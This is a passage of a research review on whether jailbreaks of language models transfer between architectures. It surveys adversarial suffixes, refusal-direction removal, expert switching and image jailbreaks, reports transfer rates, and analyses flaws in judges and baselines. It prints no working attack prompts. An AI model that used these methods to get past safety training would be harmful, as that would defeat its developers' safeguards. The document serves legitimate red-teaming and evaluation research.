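# Do jailbreaks transfer between AI architectures? Architecture-agnostic and architecture-specific attacks

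## What counts as an architecture, a jailbreak and a transfer

Companies train their language models to refuse some requests, such as requests for help with violence or fraud. A jailbreak is an input or intervention that makes a model answer a request its developers trained it to refuse. Many jailbreaks work on more than one model, so an attacker can build one on a model whose files anyone can download, then use it against a commercial service. Most of the early evidence for this came from models with the same basic design, the transformer. Several other designs are now in wide use, and whether an attack on one also works on another determines which models a newly found weakness affects and who has to fix it.

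Architecture means the design of the computation that turns input into output. It doesn't include training data, safety training or the product around the model, though their effects are easy to mistake for effects of architecture.

### How a model learns to refuse

*A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (Peláez-González, Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues, 2025) describes two main stages of training. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in an enormous body of text, much of it from the internet. It picks up grammar and facts, but also a good deal of material that developers don't want it to repeat. In preference learning, people score or rank alternative answers, and further training makes the model more likely to produce the kind they preferred, which are useful answers to ordinary requests and refusals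 of harmful ones. This changes what the model tends to write but does not reliably erase what it learned in pre-training, so a jailbreak may be able to recover the unwanted material.

Peláez-González and colleagues trace jailbreaks to three weaknesses in this process. Helpfulness and harmlessness can conflict, so a model may comply with a harmful request that looks educational. Preference data cover far less than pre-training data, so the model never learns to refuse some harmful requests. Where there are few examples of refusal, small changes to the input can stop the model from refusing. All three weaknesses depend on the data and goals of training rather than on how the network passes information around, so a model of any design that goes through the same two stages could have them.

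A model's input is a single sequence containing the system prompt (the vendor's standing instructions), the user's messages and the model's earlier answers, with special marker tokens between them. A customer of a commercial service controls the user's messages and little else, since vendors usually hide the system prompt and stop customers from writing the opening of the model's answer. Someone running the model on their own computer can write anything anywhere in the sequence.

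*SoK* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of jailbreak attacks and defences, defines a jailbreak formally. Let M be the safety-trained model and P a harmful request that it would normally refuse. The attacker applies a transformation T to get a new prompt T(P), and the model returns a response R = M(T(P)). A judge then decides from R and the original P whether R fulfils the harmful intent. The judge does not see T(P), because the transformation may have disguised the request beyond recognition. The same scheme covers attacks on the model's internals, in which the attacker alters M and leaves P unchanged.

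### The designs

A dense transformer passes text through a stack of layers and uses every parameter for every token. In each layer, attention updates each token's vector using the vectors of earlier tokens, and a feed-forward network then processes each token separately. A current example in Raschka's *LLM Architecture Gallery* is IBM's Granite 4.1 30B, which has 64 such layers. In *The Big LLM Architecture Comparison*, Raschka remarks on how similar DeepSeek V3 and Llama 4 still are in structure to GPT-2, from 2019.

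A mixture-of-experts model keeps attention but replaces most of the feed-forward networks with many smaller ones, called experts. A router picks a few experts for each token. DeepSeek V4-Pro uses 49 billion of its 1.6 trillion parameters per token. Each of its expert layers runs six of 384 experts, plus one that is always on. Mistral Large 4 uses 52 billion of its one trillion parameters per token.

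State-space models, of which Mamba is the best known, don't use attention. They keep information about earlier text in a fixed-size memory that they update at each token, so the computation needed to read another token does not grow with the length of the text. Pure versions are rare among prominent models. Raschka's *Attention Mechanism Distribution*, a count over 138 entries in the gallery, lists only one without attention, xLSTM 7B, whose recurrent layers are closely related to Mamba's.

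Hybrids are much more common, with 31 in the same count. They combine attention layers with state-space or other recurrent layers. NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra has 48 Mamba-2 layers, 48 expert layers and only 12 attention layers. Alibaba's Qwen3.8 27B has 16 attention layers and 48 layers of Gated DeltaNet, another fixed-memory mechanism. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro has 24 attention layers and 69 fixed-memory layers.

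All the models named so far are autoregressive, meaning that they generate text from left to right (Ermon, *Introducing Mercury, the World's First Commercial-Scale Diffusion Large Language Model*). A diffusion language model starts from masked positions and fills them in over several steps, using context on both sides. Current examples are Inception's commercial Mercury 2.5 and Google's DiffusionGemma 26B-A4B, released with open weights in June 2026. Willison (2026), in *DiffusionGemma*, measured the Google model at 500 tokens a second or more. By the usual naming convention, "26B-A4B" means 26 billion parameters with 4 billion active per token, so DiffusionGemma is also a mixture-of-experts model.

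A vision-language model accepts both images and text. Usually a separate encoder converts the image into vectors, which the language model processes together with the text. Gemma 4 12B has no separate encoder and feeds image data into the text network more directly. NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL attaches a vision encoder to a backbone of 8 attention, 40 Mamba-2 and 40 expert layers.

That last model is a vision-language model, a hybrid and a mixture-of-experts model, because these labels name components that can be combined freely. Whether an attack on a router can apply to a model depends on whether the model has a router, whatever else its makers call it.

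### Three questions about any attack

Security researchers classify attacks by the attacker's access to the model. White-box access includes the model's weights and internal activations, while black-box access is limited to inputs and outputs. This distinction is useful, but it doesn't separate the access needed to build an attack from the access needed to run it. Whether an attack is architecture-specific depends on which property of the model it exploits, and the access needed to build or run the attack doesn't determine that property.

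Adversarial suffixes are strings, found by automated search, that make a model more likely to comply with a request when added to it. A well-known method called GCG finds them using gradients, which requires white-box access to some model, but anyone can type the resulting text into a chat window. Cai, Arunasalam and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models*, recount that GCG prompts built on two open models, Vicuna and Guanaco, succeeded more than 45% of the time on Claude-1 and GPT-4 and more than 85% of the time on GPT-3.5. Those targets date from 2023, so the figures are weak evidence about today's models, but they do show that an attack built with one model's gradients can work on others whose weights the attacker never saw.

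This case is not unusual. Of the 34 attacks that Xu and colleagues catalogue, six need full white-box access, and all six produce a prompt. An attack that uses a model's internals is therefore not necessarily architecture-specific.

| Attack | Access to build it | Access to run it | Property it exploits | Tied to some designs? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recasting a request as role-play | Black-box | Black-box | Following instructions and playing along with context | No |
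| Adversarial suffix from a gradient search | White-box, on any source model | Black-box | Sensitivity to unusual input | Not by construction |
| Removing a refusal direction, a direction in the internal activations that controls refusal | White-box | White-box | The way the model encodes refusal | Open to experiment |
| Switching off chosen experts | White-box | White-box | Routing | Yes |

The opposite mistake is also possible. A plain text prompt that anyone could run might work by overloading a fixed-size memory or steering a router, and so be useless against a dense transformer.

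### What else differs between two models

Suppose an attack works on a dense transformer and fails on a hybrid. Architecture is one explanation among many. The two models probably also differ in:

- size and general ability;
- pre-training data;
- safety training, including which kinds of attack the developer trained against;
- the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, so that a string tuned for one model may reach another in different pieces;
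- the chat format, with its marker tokens and system prompt;
- the sampling settings under which someone serves the model;
- any filters outside the model that screen prompts or answers.

Each of these can be mistaken for an effect of architecture, and filters are the clearest example. Cai and colleagues ran a filter called LlamaGuard 2 on prompts that one automated attack had produced against a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, and it caught 71.6% of them before they reached the model. If only one of two identical models had that filter, the filtered one would seem far more robust.

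Low ability can also look like resistance to jailbreaks. Some attacks disguise a request in a code or an odd format, which the target must decode before it can comply. A weak model fails to decode the request and so answers harmlessly, while a stronger model understands it and may comply unless its safety training covered that disguise. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, suggest that failure to decode the requests may explain why encoding attacks scored low in their tests of eight open-weight models. A new architecture could look resistant for the same reason if its available models are small.

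The eight models that Maple and colleagues tested also show how little an ordinary comparison can reveal about the effect of design. Attacks raised the rate of unsafe answers by about 21 percentage points on average in the three smaller models, while three of the five larger ones gave fewer unsafe answers under attack than without it. Those three were Gemma 4 31B, a dense transformer, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6, both mixtures of experts. The smaller group included LFM2-24B-A2B, which mixes attention with convolution layers. Its result can't be attributed to those unconventional layers, because size, developer and safety training all vary along with the design, and eight models are far too few to separate their effects. Maple and colleagues treat even the difference between smaller and larger models as preliminary.

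Raschka's gallery includes better-matched pairs. Datology XL reuses the layers of Qwen3-30B-A3B with DeepSeek V4's tokenizer, and Nous Research's Arete 27B is Qwen3.8 27B with different fine-tuning. Soofi S uses the same architecture as Nemotron 3 Nano but is trained on new data, although it is a base model and would need safety training before anyone could jailbreak it. Pairs that differ only in architecture are harder to find. Kimi K3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro come close. Moonshot made K3.1 Pro by converting 24 of K3's attention layers to a sparse form and training the model further, but the extra training makes the comparison somewhat less reliable.

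### Attack success rate and transfer rate

The attack success rate is the share of harmful requests, sent using the attack, for which a human or automated judge rates the model's answer as harmful compliance.

An attack transfers when it is built on one model, the source, and succeeds against a different model, the target. Cai and colleagues count a prompt as transferable if it succeeds on both, but this doesn't settle which denominator a transfer rate should use. Suppose an attack succeeds on the source for 60 of 100 requests and on the target for 30, with 24 requests in common. The strict transfer rate is the share of prompts successful on the source that also succeed on the target, which is 24 out of 60, or 40%. Many studies instead report the target's plain attack success rate, here 30%, and call that transfer. Both measures are legitimate, but rates from different papers are comparable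 only if they use the same denominator.

Now suppose that the target already complies with 25 of the same 100 requests when there is no attack. Most of the headline figure of 30% then reflects the target's ordinary behaviour, and the attack added five percentage points.

The five-point increase is a net figure, so it can hide different success rates. The attack may have left the 25 compliant answers unchanged and succeeded on five of the 75 requests that the target had refused, or about 7%. Or it may have succeeded on ten of those 75, about 13%, while confusing the target on five requests it used to answer. In both cases the target complies with 30% of the 100 requests. In the second case, a 95% confidence interval for the net effect runs from roughly −2.5 to +12.5 points, which includes zero, so the experiment would not establish that the attack transfers.

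Real baselines are often this high. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes a widely used evaluation in which models complied with between 31% and 52% of the "harmful" requests before any attack. The requests were part of the problem. Some asked about things like dating apps, and only one of the ten in the political activities category clearly broke the usage policy it was meant to test.

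Maple and colleagues' main measure, the Resilience Gap, is the unsafe-answer rate under attack minus the rate for the same requests without an attack. Averaged over their panel, the rate rose from 11.08% to 18.65%, a gap of 7.57 percentage points. The subtraction matters because similar rates under attack can hide different effects. Under attack, the models gave unsafe answers to 16.67% of requests about violent crime and 17.67% of requests for sexual content. Without an attack, the rates were 1.56% and 20.31%, so the attacks raised the rate by 15.11 points for violent crime and lowered it by 2.64 points for sexual content. In their survey of attacks on AI agents, Mia, Wu and colleagues (2026) also treat safety on plain harmful requests and robustness to jailbreaks as separate properties.

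The baseline also has to allow the same number of attempts as the attack. Models usually answer with some randomness, so a request that succeeds with probability p on one try succeeds at least once in K tries with probability 1 − (1 − p)^K. This probability is 98% for p = 0.01 and K = 392, the number of tries in one published attack. Chouldechova and colleagues sampled 50 answers to each unaltered request from Llama 2 7B Chat and got at least one success on 83% of the requests. An earlier study of that model reported 88% for its best jailbreak, with about as many tries and a slightly different judge. If a transfer result compares the best of many attempts with a single-attempt baseline, the higher success rate may come from the extra attempts rather than the jailbreak.

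### Why lenient judges inflate transfer

Studies disagree about what counts as a successful jailbreak. Maple and colleagues found three thresholds in the papers whose attacks they tried to reproduce: the model does not explicitly refuse, it makes a substantive attempt, or it fulfils the harmful aim. Early work often checked only whether the answer opened with a stock refusal phrase. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) calls that a weak proxy for compliance, since a model can avoid refusing and still give a useless answer.

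The effect on the numbers follows from a short formula in Chouldechova and colleagues. Let α be the true success rate, TPR the share of real successes that the judge flags, and FPR the share of failures that it wrongly flags. On average,

measured rate = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α).

Suppose a judge has a true positive rate of 0.9 and a false positive rate of 0.2. If an attack's true success rate is 80% on the source model and 5% on the target, the judge will measure 76% and 23.5%. The error is larger on the target, where it makes transfer look stronger than it is, because false positives come from failed attempts and an attack that transfers poorly mostly fails.

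Subtracting a baseline helps if the judge's error rates are the same with and without the attack. The FPR term then cancels, and the measured gap equals (TPR − FPR) times the true gap. In the example, if the target never complies without the attack, the measured baseline is 20% and the measured gap is 3.5 points, compared with a true gap of five. But attacks change the kind of answer a model gives. Without an attack, the target mostly returns short, plain refusals that are easy to recognise. Under attack, it may ramble, continue a story or answer a garbled version of the question. If the judge wrongly flags 2% of the plain refusals and 20% of the rambling answers, the measured gap rises to 21.5 points.

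Judges probably do behave this way. The one in Maple and colleagues' benchmark wrongly flagged 37.9% of safe answers in a hand-labelled set. It must have erred less often across the whole benchmark, because the overall rate under attack was only 18.65%. The mistakes must therefore cluster in certain kinds of answer, and Maple and colleagues report that answers to attacked prompts are harder for both people and machines to judge. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly, Lu and colleagues, 2024) found that successes can also be hollow because jailbreaks that get past a model's safety training tend to make it less capable, so it complies but delivers little.

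Some judges handle this much better than others. Mu ran six of them on the same human-labelled answers, using the same underlying model for the five that need one. On 330 answers with no outright refusals, more than a third of the successes reported by the JailbreakBench judge, which gives a single overall verdict, were failures according to the human labels. JADES, a judge that breaks each request into parts and scores them separately, wrongly counted only 3.9% of the failures as successes.

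Comparisons between architectures can mislead if the judge makes different errors on different models. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which attacks on two systems have the same true success rate of 50% and the judge is 80% accurate on both. Because the judge makes more false positives on one system and misses more successes on the other, the measured rates are 60% and 46%. Researchers testing Claude 2.1 noticed a similar problem. The model had a distinctive way of answering safely that their judges often marked as harmful, a mistake they seldom saw with other models. An architecture that produces text in an unfamiliar style could cause the same error, and the resulting difference in measured success rates would look like an effect of the architecture. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend checking for this by having people label a sample of answers from each model tested,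 but jailbreak studies rarely do so.

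## Theory: why inputs can transfer when internal perturbations do not

Adversarial suffixes such as those from GCG can work on models other than the ones they were built on. Someone with white-box access can also leave the text alone and add a vector to a model's internal activations, but a vector that is very effective on that model can have almost no effect on another. Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) argue in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* that this pattern is general. They argue that attacks on the input can transfer because models receive the same kind of input and learn similar responses to it, while attacks on a representation depend on the coordinates in which a particular model happens to store its information.

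### Two networks that compute the same function

The argument starts from an extreme case. Network A turns an input x into a representation φ(x), which is a list of H numbers, and its output is a weighted sum of those numbers:

f(x) = w · φ(x).

The vector of weights, w, is the readout. Network B holds the same information in different coordinates. An invertible matrix Q relates the two, so that B's representation is Q⁻¹φ(x) and its readout is Qᵀw. The two changes cancel out:

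(Qᵀw) · (Q⁻¹φ(x)) = w · φ(x).

A and B therefore give the same output for every input, and nobody could tell them apart from the outside.

Now suppose an attacker changes the input from x to x + δ. A and B still give the same output, because they agree on every input. The attack therefore does exactly as much harm to B as to A.

If the attacker instead adds δ to the representation, A's output changes by w · δ and B's by (Qᵀw) · δ, or w · (Qδ). These changes may be equal by chance for a particular δ, but they are equal for every δ only if Qᵀw = w, meaning that A and B have the same readout. For example, let H = 2, and suppose that A outputs the first number in its representation, while B stores the same value as its second number and outputs that. Adding 1 to the first number in each representation raises A's output by 1 and leaves B's unchanged.

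If Q is a random rotation or reflection, the perturbation that most harms A does no harm to B on average. For a fixed length, that perturbation points along w. Let R be the harm it does to B divided by the harm it does to A. R is the cosine of the angle between the two readouts. Since Q is random, B's readout points in a random direction, so R behaves like one coordinate of a random unit vector in H dimensions. The squares of the H coordinates add up to 1, so by symmetry each square averages 1/H. The distribution of R is also symmetric about 0, so R has mean 0 and variance 1/H.

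Language models with seven or eight billion parameters commonly have H = 4096. The expected value of |R| is then about √(2/(πH)) ≈ 0.012, so on average the perturbation keeps little more than 1% of its effect. Half the time, the remaining effect pushes B's output the wrong way for the attacker. The probability that |R| ≥ t is at most 2 exp(−(H − 1)t²/2), which is less than 3 in a billion for t = 0.1. A larger perturbation could compensate, but it would typically have to be about 80 times as large, and the attacker would still have to guess its sign.

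### Tests on real networks

To test whether real networks behave this way, Gupta and colleagues trained ten ResNet18 image classifiers on a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. The networks differed only in their random seed, and each reached about 95% accuracy. The researchers then searched for a single perturbation, applied either to the pixels or to the activations at one of four depths, that would make a network mistake images of one class for another. They used one, three, five or seven networks in each search.

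Pixel perturbations worked about as well on the other networks as on the source networks, or slightly less well. Activation perturbations worked on the source networks but mostly failed on the others. Allowing larger perturbations or building them on more networks did not improve transfer. Some first-layer perturbations partly transferred, possibly because the networks' representations have not diverged much by that point.

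For language models, the internal attack was a soft prompt, a series of 80 vectors placed before the request. Soft prompts take the place of the vectors into which a model converts its tokens, but they need not correspond to any real words. They only fit models whose vectors have the same length, so the researchers sorted eight models into three groups:

| Length of vectors (H) | Models |
|---|---|
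| 2048 | Qwen3 1.7B, Llama 3.2 1B |
| 4096 | Llama 8B, Mistral 7B, Qwen3 8B |
| 5120 | Llama 2 13B, Qwen3 14B, Mistral Nemo |

A judge model scored the answers from 1 to 5 for being both harmful and helpful. Soft prompts that raised the score on their source model rarely raised it on another model in the group. Success on the source model varied a lot between the five runs on each model, which Gupta and colleagues acknowledge as a limit on their conclusions. They also did not run a text attack on the same eight models for comparison. Instead, they cite the 2023 GCG results, which involved other models and a different scoring method.

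Soft prompts did transfer between closely related models. The researchers fine-tuned a three-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on three different datasets and saved it at intervals, producing 13 versions. A soft prompt built on one version worked consistently on the others, often as well as on the original one. The versions also stored information in nearly the same coordinates. The average cosine similarity between two versions' representations of the same text was above 0.9, compared with less than 0.05 for independently developed models.

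A second measure, centred kernel alignment, measures how far two models represent the same texts as similar to one another, and rotating all of one model's representations does not change the score. Some pairs of independent models scored as high as 0.99 and others around 0.4. Networks A and B would have a high score and a cosine similarity near zero, because they have the same arrangement of information in different coordinates. The high scores are only suggestive evidence of this pattern, since the formula that Gupta and colleagues print leaves out the centring step. Without that step, a large component common to all the vectors can push the score towards 1 by itself.

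Their last main test used text suffixes to attack 16 vision-language models from a research collection called Prismatic. They built each suffix on two of the models and tried it on the other 14, with no image input. A single attack's success rate could range from 0 to 100% across the target models. Suffixes seemed to transfer better between models that shared a language model, while sharing a vision encoder made little or no difference. The theory guarantees transfer only between networks that agree on every input, which real models don't do.

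### The image puzzle

Gupta and colleagues developed their argument to explain why image jailbreaks failed to transfer between vision-language models in a 2024 study. The result was surprising because perturbed images were known to fool many image classifiers at once, and text suffixes could transfer between language models. *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* (Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues, 2024) tested more than 40 open models, using images built against single models and against three groups of eight. Every image jailbroke every model it was built on, for many different requests, and jailbreaking eight models took about as many steps as jailbreaking one. But the images had little or no effect on any other model, even one with the same vision encoder or language model.

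The researchers found two exceptions, both among very similar models. The first was a group of models that started from identical weights and trained on overlapping data. An image built on one of them raised the judge's score for harmful and helpful answers on the others from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with about 87.5% on the source. The second was later checkpoints of the source model, where the effect faded as training went on. The source had made one pass through its training data. On the checkpoint that had made three, the image raised the score to only about 40%, from roughly 30% with no attack.

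Images did not always transfer between models with identical starting weights. These models contain a projector, a small network that converts the vision encoder's output into vectors that the language model can process. Some developers train the projector alone before training it together with the language model (two-stage training), while others train both together from the start (one-stage training). An image built on a one-stage model did not transfer to an otherwise identical two-stage model. An image built on eight models closely related to the target transferred almost as well as possible, except when the target was the two-stage model.

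Gupta and colleagues' explanation centres on the projector. A language model receives text as tokens from a fixed vocabulary, but it receives an image as a series of vectors that can take almost any value. An image therefore resembles a perturbation of the language model's internal activations, with the projector determining the perturbation's coordinates. They compared the representations of 100 photographs in different models and found that no two models matched just after the projector. By the final layer, models that shared a language model were very similar again. They also optimised perturbations directly on the projector's output vectors, using only the language model that follows, and these did transfer.

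This fits the details of the 2024 results well. Two-stage training begins the joint phase with a different projector, so it should block transfer even when everything else starts the same. Models with identical starting weights and overlapping data should have similar projectors, and further training should make those projectors less similar. Schaeffer and colleagues had suspected that the connection between the vision encoder and the language model was critical.

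They also suggested a different explanation, that an image gives the attacker too much freedom. By their rough count, a 20-token suffix can take about 10¹⁰⁰ forms, and a modest-sized image about 10²⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰. A search through so many images will easily find one that exploits the quirks of a particular model, or of eight models at once. If this is right, restricting the search should improve transfer even if the projectors differ as much as before.

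The projector account doesn't easily explain results from Chameleon, an early-fusion model that converts images into discrete tokens and processes them in the same sequence as text. *Gradient-based Jailbreak Images for Multimodal Fusion Models* (Rando, Korevaar and colleagues, 2024) reports that jailbreak images built on Chameleon 7B didn't transfer either. The best images succeeded on 72.5% of new requests with Chameleon 7B, but on none with Chameleon 30B and on 10% with LLaVA-1.6, which complied with 8.8% of the requests without any attack. Text suffixes built on the same model succeeded on up to 6.3% of requests with Chameleon 30B and 41.3% with LLaVA-1.6.

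The Chameleon evidence also has weaknesses. The most successful type of image relied on a substitute for the model's image tokenizer, and it failed even on the source model when the researchers restored the ordinary tokenizer. Another type is a fairer test because it still worked on the source model with the ordinary tokenizer, for 47.5% of requests, and it worked for none on Chameleon 30B. But Chameleon 30B refused 98.8% of the harmful requests without an attack, and Chameleon models often refuse harmless ones too, so a weak transfer effect would be hard to detect. Gupta and colleagues suggest that the Chameleon models also represent images too differently for attacks to transfer, but they did not test early-fusion models like Chameleon.

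### Image jailbreaks that do transfer

Later work gradually overturned the broad claim that image jailbreaks hardly transfer, but it is easy to read too much into the earlier results. *FORCE* (Lin, Paren and colleagues, 2025) built attack images using LLaVA-1.5 and allowed up to 100 different images for each request. Standard image attacks succeeded on about 50% of requests against three models that connect a vision encoder to a language model through an adapter, such as a projector. They succeeded on about 7% against Llama 3.2 Vision and Qwen2.5-VL, which the paper classes as early-fusion models. With one image per request, success on GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro was between 0 and 3%, even with the paper's improved method.

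Lin and colleagues' comparison doesn't establish that attacks struggle to transfer between architectures, which is how they interpret the gap between 50% and 7%. Llama 3.2 Vision and Qwen2.5-VL have separate vision encoders, so it is doubtful that they belong in the early-fusion class, and they also differ from the other targets in age and safety training. The main results also lack a baseline of 100 attempts without an attack, which matters because some of the targets comply easily. *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (Cui, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that LLaVA-1.6 Mistral complied with 21% of the requests in AdvBench, a common benchmark, with no attack. Lin and colleagues report 35% for the standard attack on the same model and benchmark, with up to 100 attempts.

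Lin and colleagues give a more useful explanation of why images fail to transfer. The images they examined relied on fine visual detail and on features specific to the source model's early layers. Even tiny changes to the source model's weights stopped an image from working, so its failure on a different model is unsurprising.

Cui and colleagues built a single image on Qwen2-VL 7B and used it for every request and every target. On five other open models, average success on AdvBench was 52%, against 6% with no attack. On another benchmark, SafeBench, it was 71% against 41%. Part of this came from wording that accompanied the image, but a separate test on four of the targets shows what the image added. These are the AdvBench results:

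| Model | No attack | Accompanying text only | Text and image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL 7B (source) | 0.4% | 10.2% | 72.7% |
| Qwen-VL-Chat | 1.9% | 10.4% | 71.9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 0.0% | 0.4% | 35.8% |
| GLM-4.1V 9B | 2.1% | 2.1% | 30.0% |
| LLaVA-1.6 Mistral 7B | 21.4% | 91.2% | 92.9% |

On LLaVA, the attack's success came almost entirely from the text. On the other three targets, the image raised the success rate by 28 to 62 percentage points. Two of these targets come from the same family as the source model, but the third, GLM-4.1V, comes from a different developer. Qwen2.5-VL is one of the two models on which Lin and colleagues' attacks had mostly failed, so whatever protected it from those attacks does not stop all images made with other models.

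The results also favour the explanation based on the attacker's freedom. When Cui and colleagues removed their method's restrictions on the image, success on SafeBench rose from 82% to 90% on the source model and fell from 72% to 52% on the four targets. The restricted images contained patterns resembling text, and Cui and colleagues argue that these transfer because vision-language models of many designs learn to read text in pictures. FigStep, an older attack that presents the harmful request as legible text in an image, exploits the same ability. It needs a new image for each request but no access to any model's weights, and it averaged 67% on the five SafeBench targets.

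The single image was less effective against commercial models, raising average success on GPT-4.1 nano, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Claude 3 Haiku from 20% to 32%. These are small, older models, and Cui and colleagues left the most harmful requests out of this test.

*Jailbreak Connectivity* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports higher success rates on newer systems, from experiments run in September and October 2026. Images built on Qwen3-VL 8B succeeded on 70% of requests with InternVL3.5 8B and 79% with Gemma 3 12B. Both models complied with about 5% of plain text requests. On the commercial models, success was 42% for GPT-5.6 and 47% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, compared with 17% and 20% for FigStep.

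Not all of this is transfer in the strict sense, because Zhang and colleagues guided the search with small classifiers trained on each target's own responses, which required querying the target beforehand. Without the classifier that predicted refusals, success on InternVL3.5 fell from 70% to 39%. However, Zhang and colleagues also ran Lin and colleagues' method, which uses no information from the target, from the same source model, and it still reached 66% on InternVL3.5 and 75% on Gemma 3. Image jailbreaks can therefore transfer between open models from different developers without feedback from the target. For recent commercial models, the high success rates so far come from attacks that used such feedback.

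A single image used for many requests also transferred, though less well. Zhang and colleagues tried such an image on 40 new requests, and it worked on an average of 34 with the source model and 22 with InternVL3.5.

### Real models are neither identical nor random

The proof cannot explain why image jailbreaks failed to transfer in the newer results. The theory defines a perturbed image as a changed input, so an image jailbreak would transfer perfectly between two vision-language models that computed the same function, however different their projectors were. Gupta and colleagues explain the failure by an analogy between images and internal perturbations. The analogy is reasonable, but it is separate from the proof and needs its own evidence.

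A simpler account explains both the failures and the successes. Training makes models respond similarly to ordinary inputs, such as normal sentences and photographs. An attack on the input transfers if the models also respond similarly to the unusual inputs that the attacker uses. Two models may respond differently to an image full of meaningless fine detail, yet respond alike to one containing shapes that resemble letters. The account is also consistent with text suffixes that always work on one target and never on another. However, it predicts little, because measuring whether two models respond similarly to an attacker's inputs is very close to measuring transfer.

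The assumption of a random rotation is also unrealistic. Gupta and colleagues note that real networks may differ by much more than a rotation. Networks can also differ by much less, as the 13 versions of Llama 3 show. The theoretical model also has only a single weighted sum after the point of attack, whereas a real perturbation usually passes through many more layers, each of which can amplify or cancel it. The figure of 3 in a billion describes the case where coordinates are completely unrelated, not the probability that an internal attack will transfer between two actual language models.

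The ResNet experiment is the most important test for the question of architecture. Its ten networks had the same design and training data and differed only in random seed, yet most internal perturbations did not transfer between them. The soft-prompt test also used a single type of architecture, since all eight of its language models were dense transformers. So if a perturbation built on a transformer fails on a Mamba model, this is not evidence that architecture matters unless the experimenter has shown that the same kind of perturbation transfers between two independently trained transformers.

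The proof holds whether the function φ describes a network built from attention layers, a fixed-size memory or a set of experts. The theory therefore gives no reason to expect a difference in architecture to stop a text attack if the two models have learned to respond to text in similar ways, which has to be tested by experiment.

Gupta and colleagues cite research suggesting that representations converge as models get larger, and they raise the possibility that one internal perturbation might eventually work on many models. That would require more than a similar arrangement of information, because a perturbation copied between networks A and B fails even though they arrange their information identically up to a change of coordinates.

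An attacker who knew Q could get around this, because adding Q⁻¹δ to B's representation does exactly the same harm as adding δ to A's. The later section on internal interventions covers whether a rotation can align two real models well enough for this. An attacker with white-box access to B may not need Q and can build a new perturbation in B directly. In the 2024 image study, building a new perturbation worked on every model the researchers attacked.

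## Controlled tests of the same prompts on many transformers

Sending the same prompts to many models is the most direct way to find out whether they respond to text in similar ways. Most experiments of this kind have used only transformers, so they can't show whether a jailbreak transfers between architectures. But they measure how much transfer varies among models with nearly the same architecture, and any claim about architecture has to allow for that variation.

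### Conflicting results on adversarial suffixes

*Investigating Adversarial Trigger Transfer in Large Language Models* (Meade, Patel and Reddy, 2025) tested adversarial suffixes on 13 open models and found that they transferred inconsistently. Many researchers had concluded that suffixes transfer in general after Zou and colleagues, who devised GCG, reported in 2023 that suffixes built on open models also worked on commercial ones.

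They built new suffixes using the same groups of source models as Zou and colleagues. For each suffix, they measured how much it raised the attack success rate on 25 requests compared with using no suffix. Some suffixes worked on MPT 7B, Guanaco 7B and Koala 7B. On six other models, two each from the Llama 2, Gemma and Starling families, the average increase was close to zero. Two other automated attacks also transferred inconsistently, and did worst on these six models.

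The developers of those six models had trained them for safety with preference learning. The other seven models had learned to refuse only by imitating example answers. Zou and colleagues had tested few open models trained with preference learning, which explains much of the disagreement. When Meade and colleagues followed the original procedure, their results on four models that both teams had studied were similar to those in the 2023 paper. The same suffixes had no effect on Llama 2 7B, for which the 2023 paper gives no transfer result.

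The two teams also summarised their results differently: the original procedure reports the best of several suffixes, while Meade and colleagues mainly report averages. This matters because suffixes vary so much in how well they transfer. Huang, Shah and colleagues (2025) found in *Stronger Universal and Transferable Attacks by Suppressing Refusals* that fewer than 10% of suffixes built on one model and one request transfer widely. Picking the best of 50 suffixes raised the transfer rate to Mistral v0.2 from 22% to 82%, although choosing and scoring the suffix on the same requests somewhat inflates the result. Even so, a GCG suffix built on Llama 3 succeeded on only 20% of requests with GPT-3.5, and on 0 to 2% with GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini.

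Suffixes also work much better when they are built for the target model and requests than when they are reused. In the discussion of *Jailbreak steering generalization*, a reader asked why suffixes had succeeded only about 3% of the time on Vicuna 13B, when the 2023 paper reported more than 95%. The researchers replied that they had reused existing suffixes. When they built new ones for that model and those requests, the suffixes performed about as well as other effective jailbreaks.

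Preference learning may not fully explain why the six models resisted. OpenChat 3.5 had no such safety training, yet suffixes mostly failed on it too. The Starling models are further-trained versions of OpenChat 3.5, so they may have inherited their resistance. Even suffixes built on the six models often had little effect. On Llama 2 13B, they raised the success rate by only four percentage points on average. Suffixes built on Llama 2 7B failed on Llama 2 13B, but this is weak evidence about transfer within a model family, because Llama 2 13B resists even suffixes built on it.

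Huang and colleagues found that attack success differed between two models with the same architecture, Vicuna v1.5 and Llama 2. Vicuna v1.5 is a fine-tuned version of Llama 2, so the two also share a tokenizer and pre-training. GCG suffixes built on Llama 3 succeeded on 12% of requests with Vicuna and none with Llama 2. The strongest attack in the paper succeeded on 82% with Vicuna and 8% with Llama 2, a gap of 74 points that is probably due to their different fine-tuning.

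### Why some suffixes transfer and others do not

In *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025) looked for measurable properties that distinguish suffixes that transfer from those that don't. They built 10,000 suffixes on each of two small models, Qwen2.5 3B and Llama 3.2 1B, and used 100 existing ones for each of two larger models. They tested whether suffixes transfer between requests on the same model and between models.

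Their measures use the refusal direction, which they calculate by subtracting a model's average representation of harmless requests from its average representation of harmful ones. Suppose that this direction points along the first of two coordinates. A harmful request has the representation (5, 1), and adding a suffix changes it to (2, 5). Three numbers describe what happened:

- The request's alignment with refusal, before the suffix, is 5.
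- The suffix's push away from refusal is 5 − 2 = 3.
- The sideways shift, at right angles to the refusal direction, is 5 − 1 = 4.

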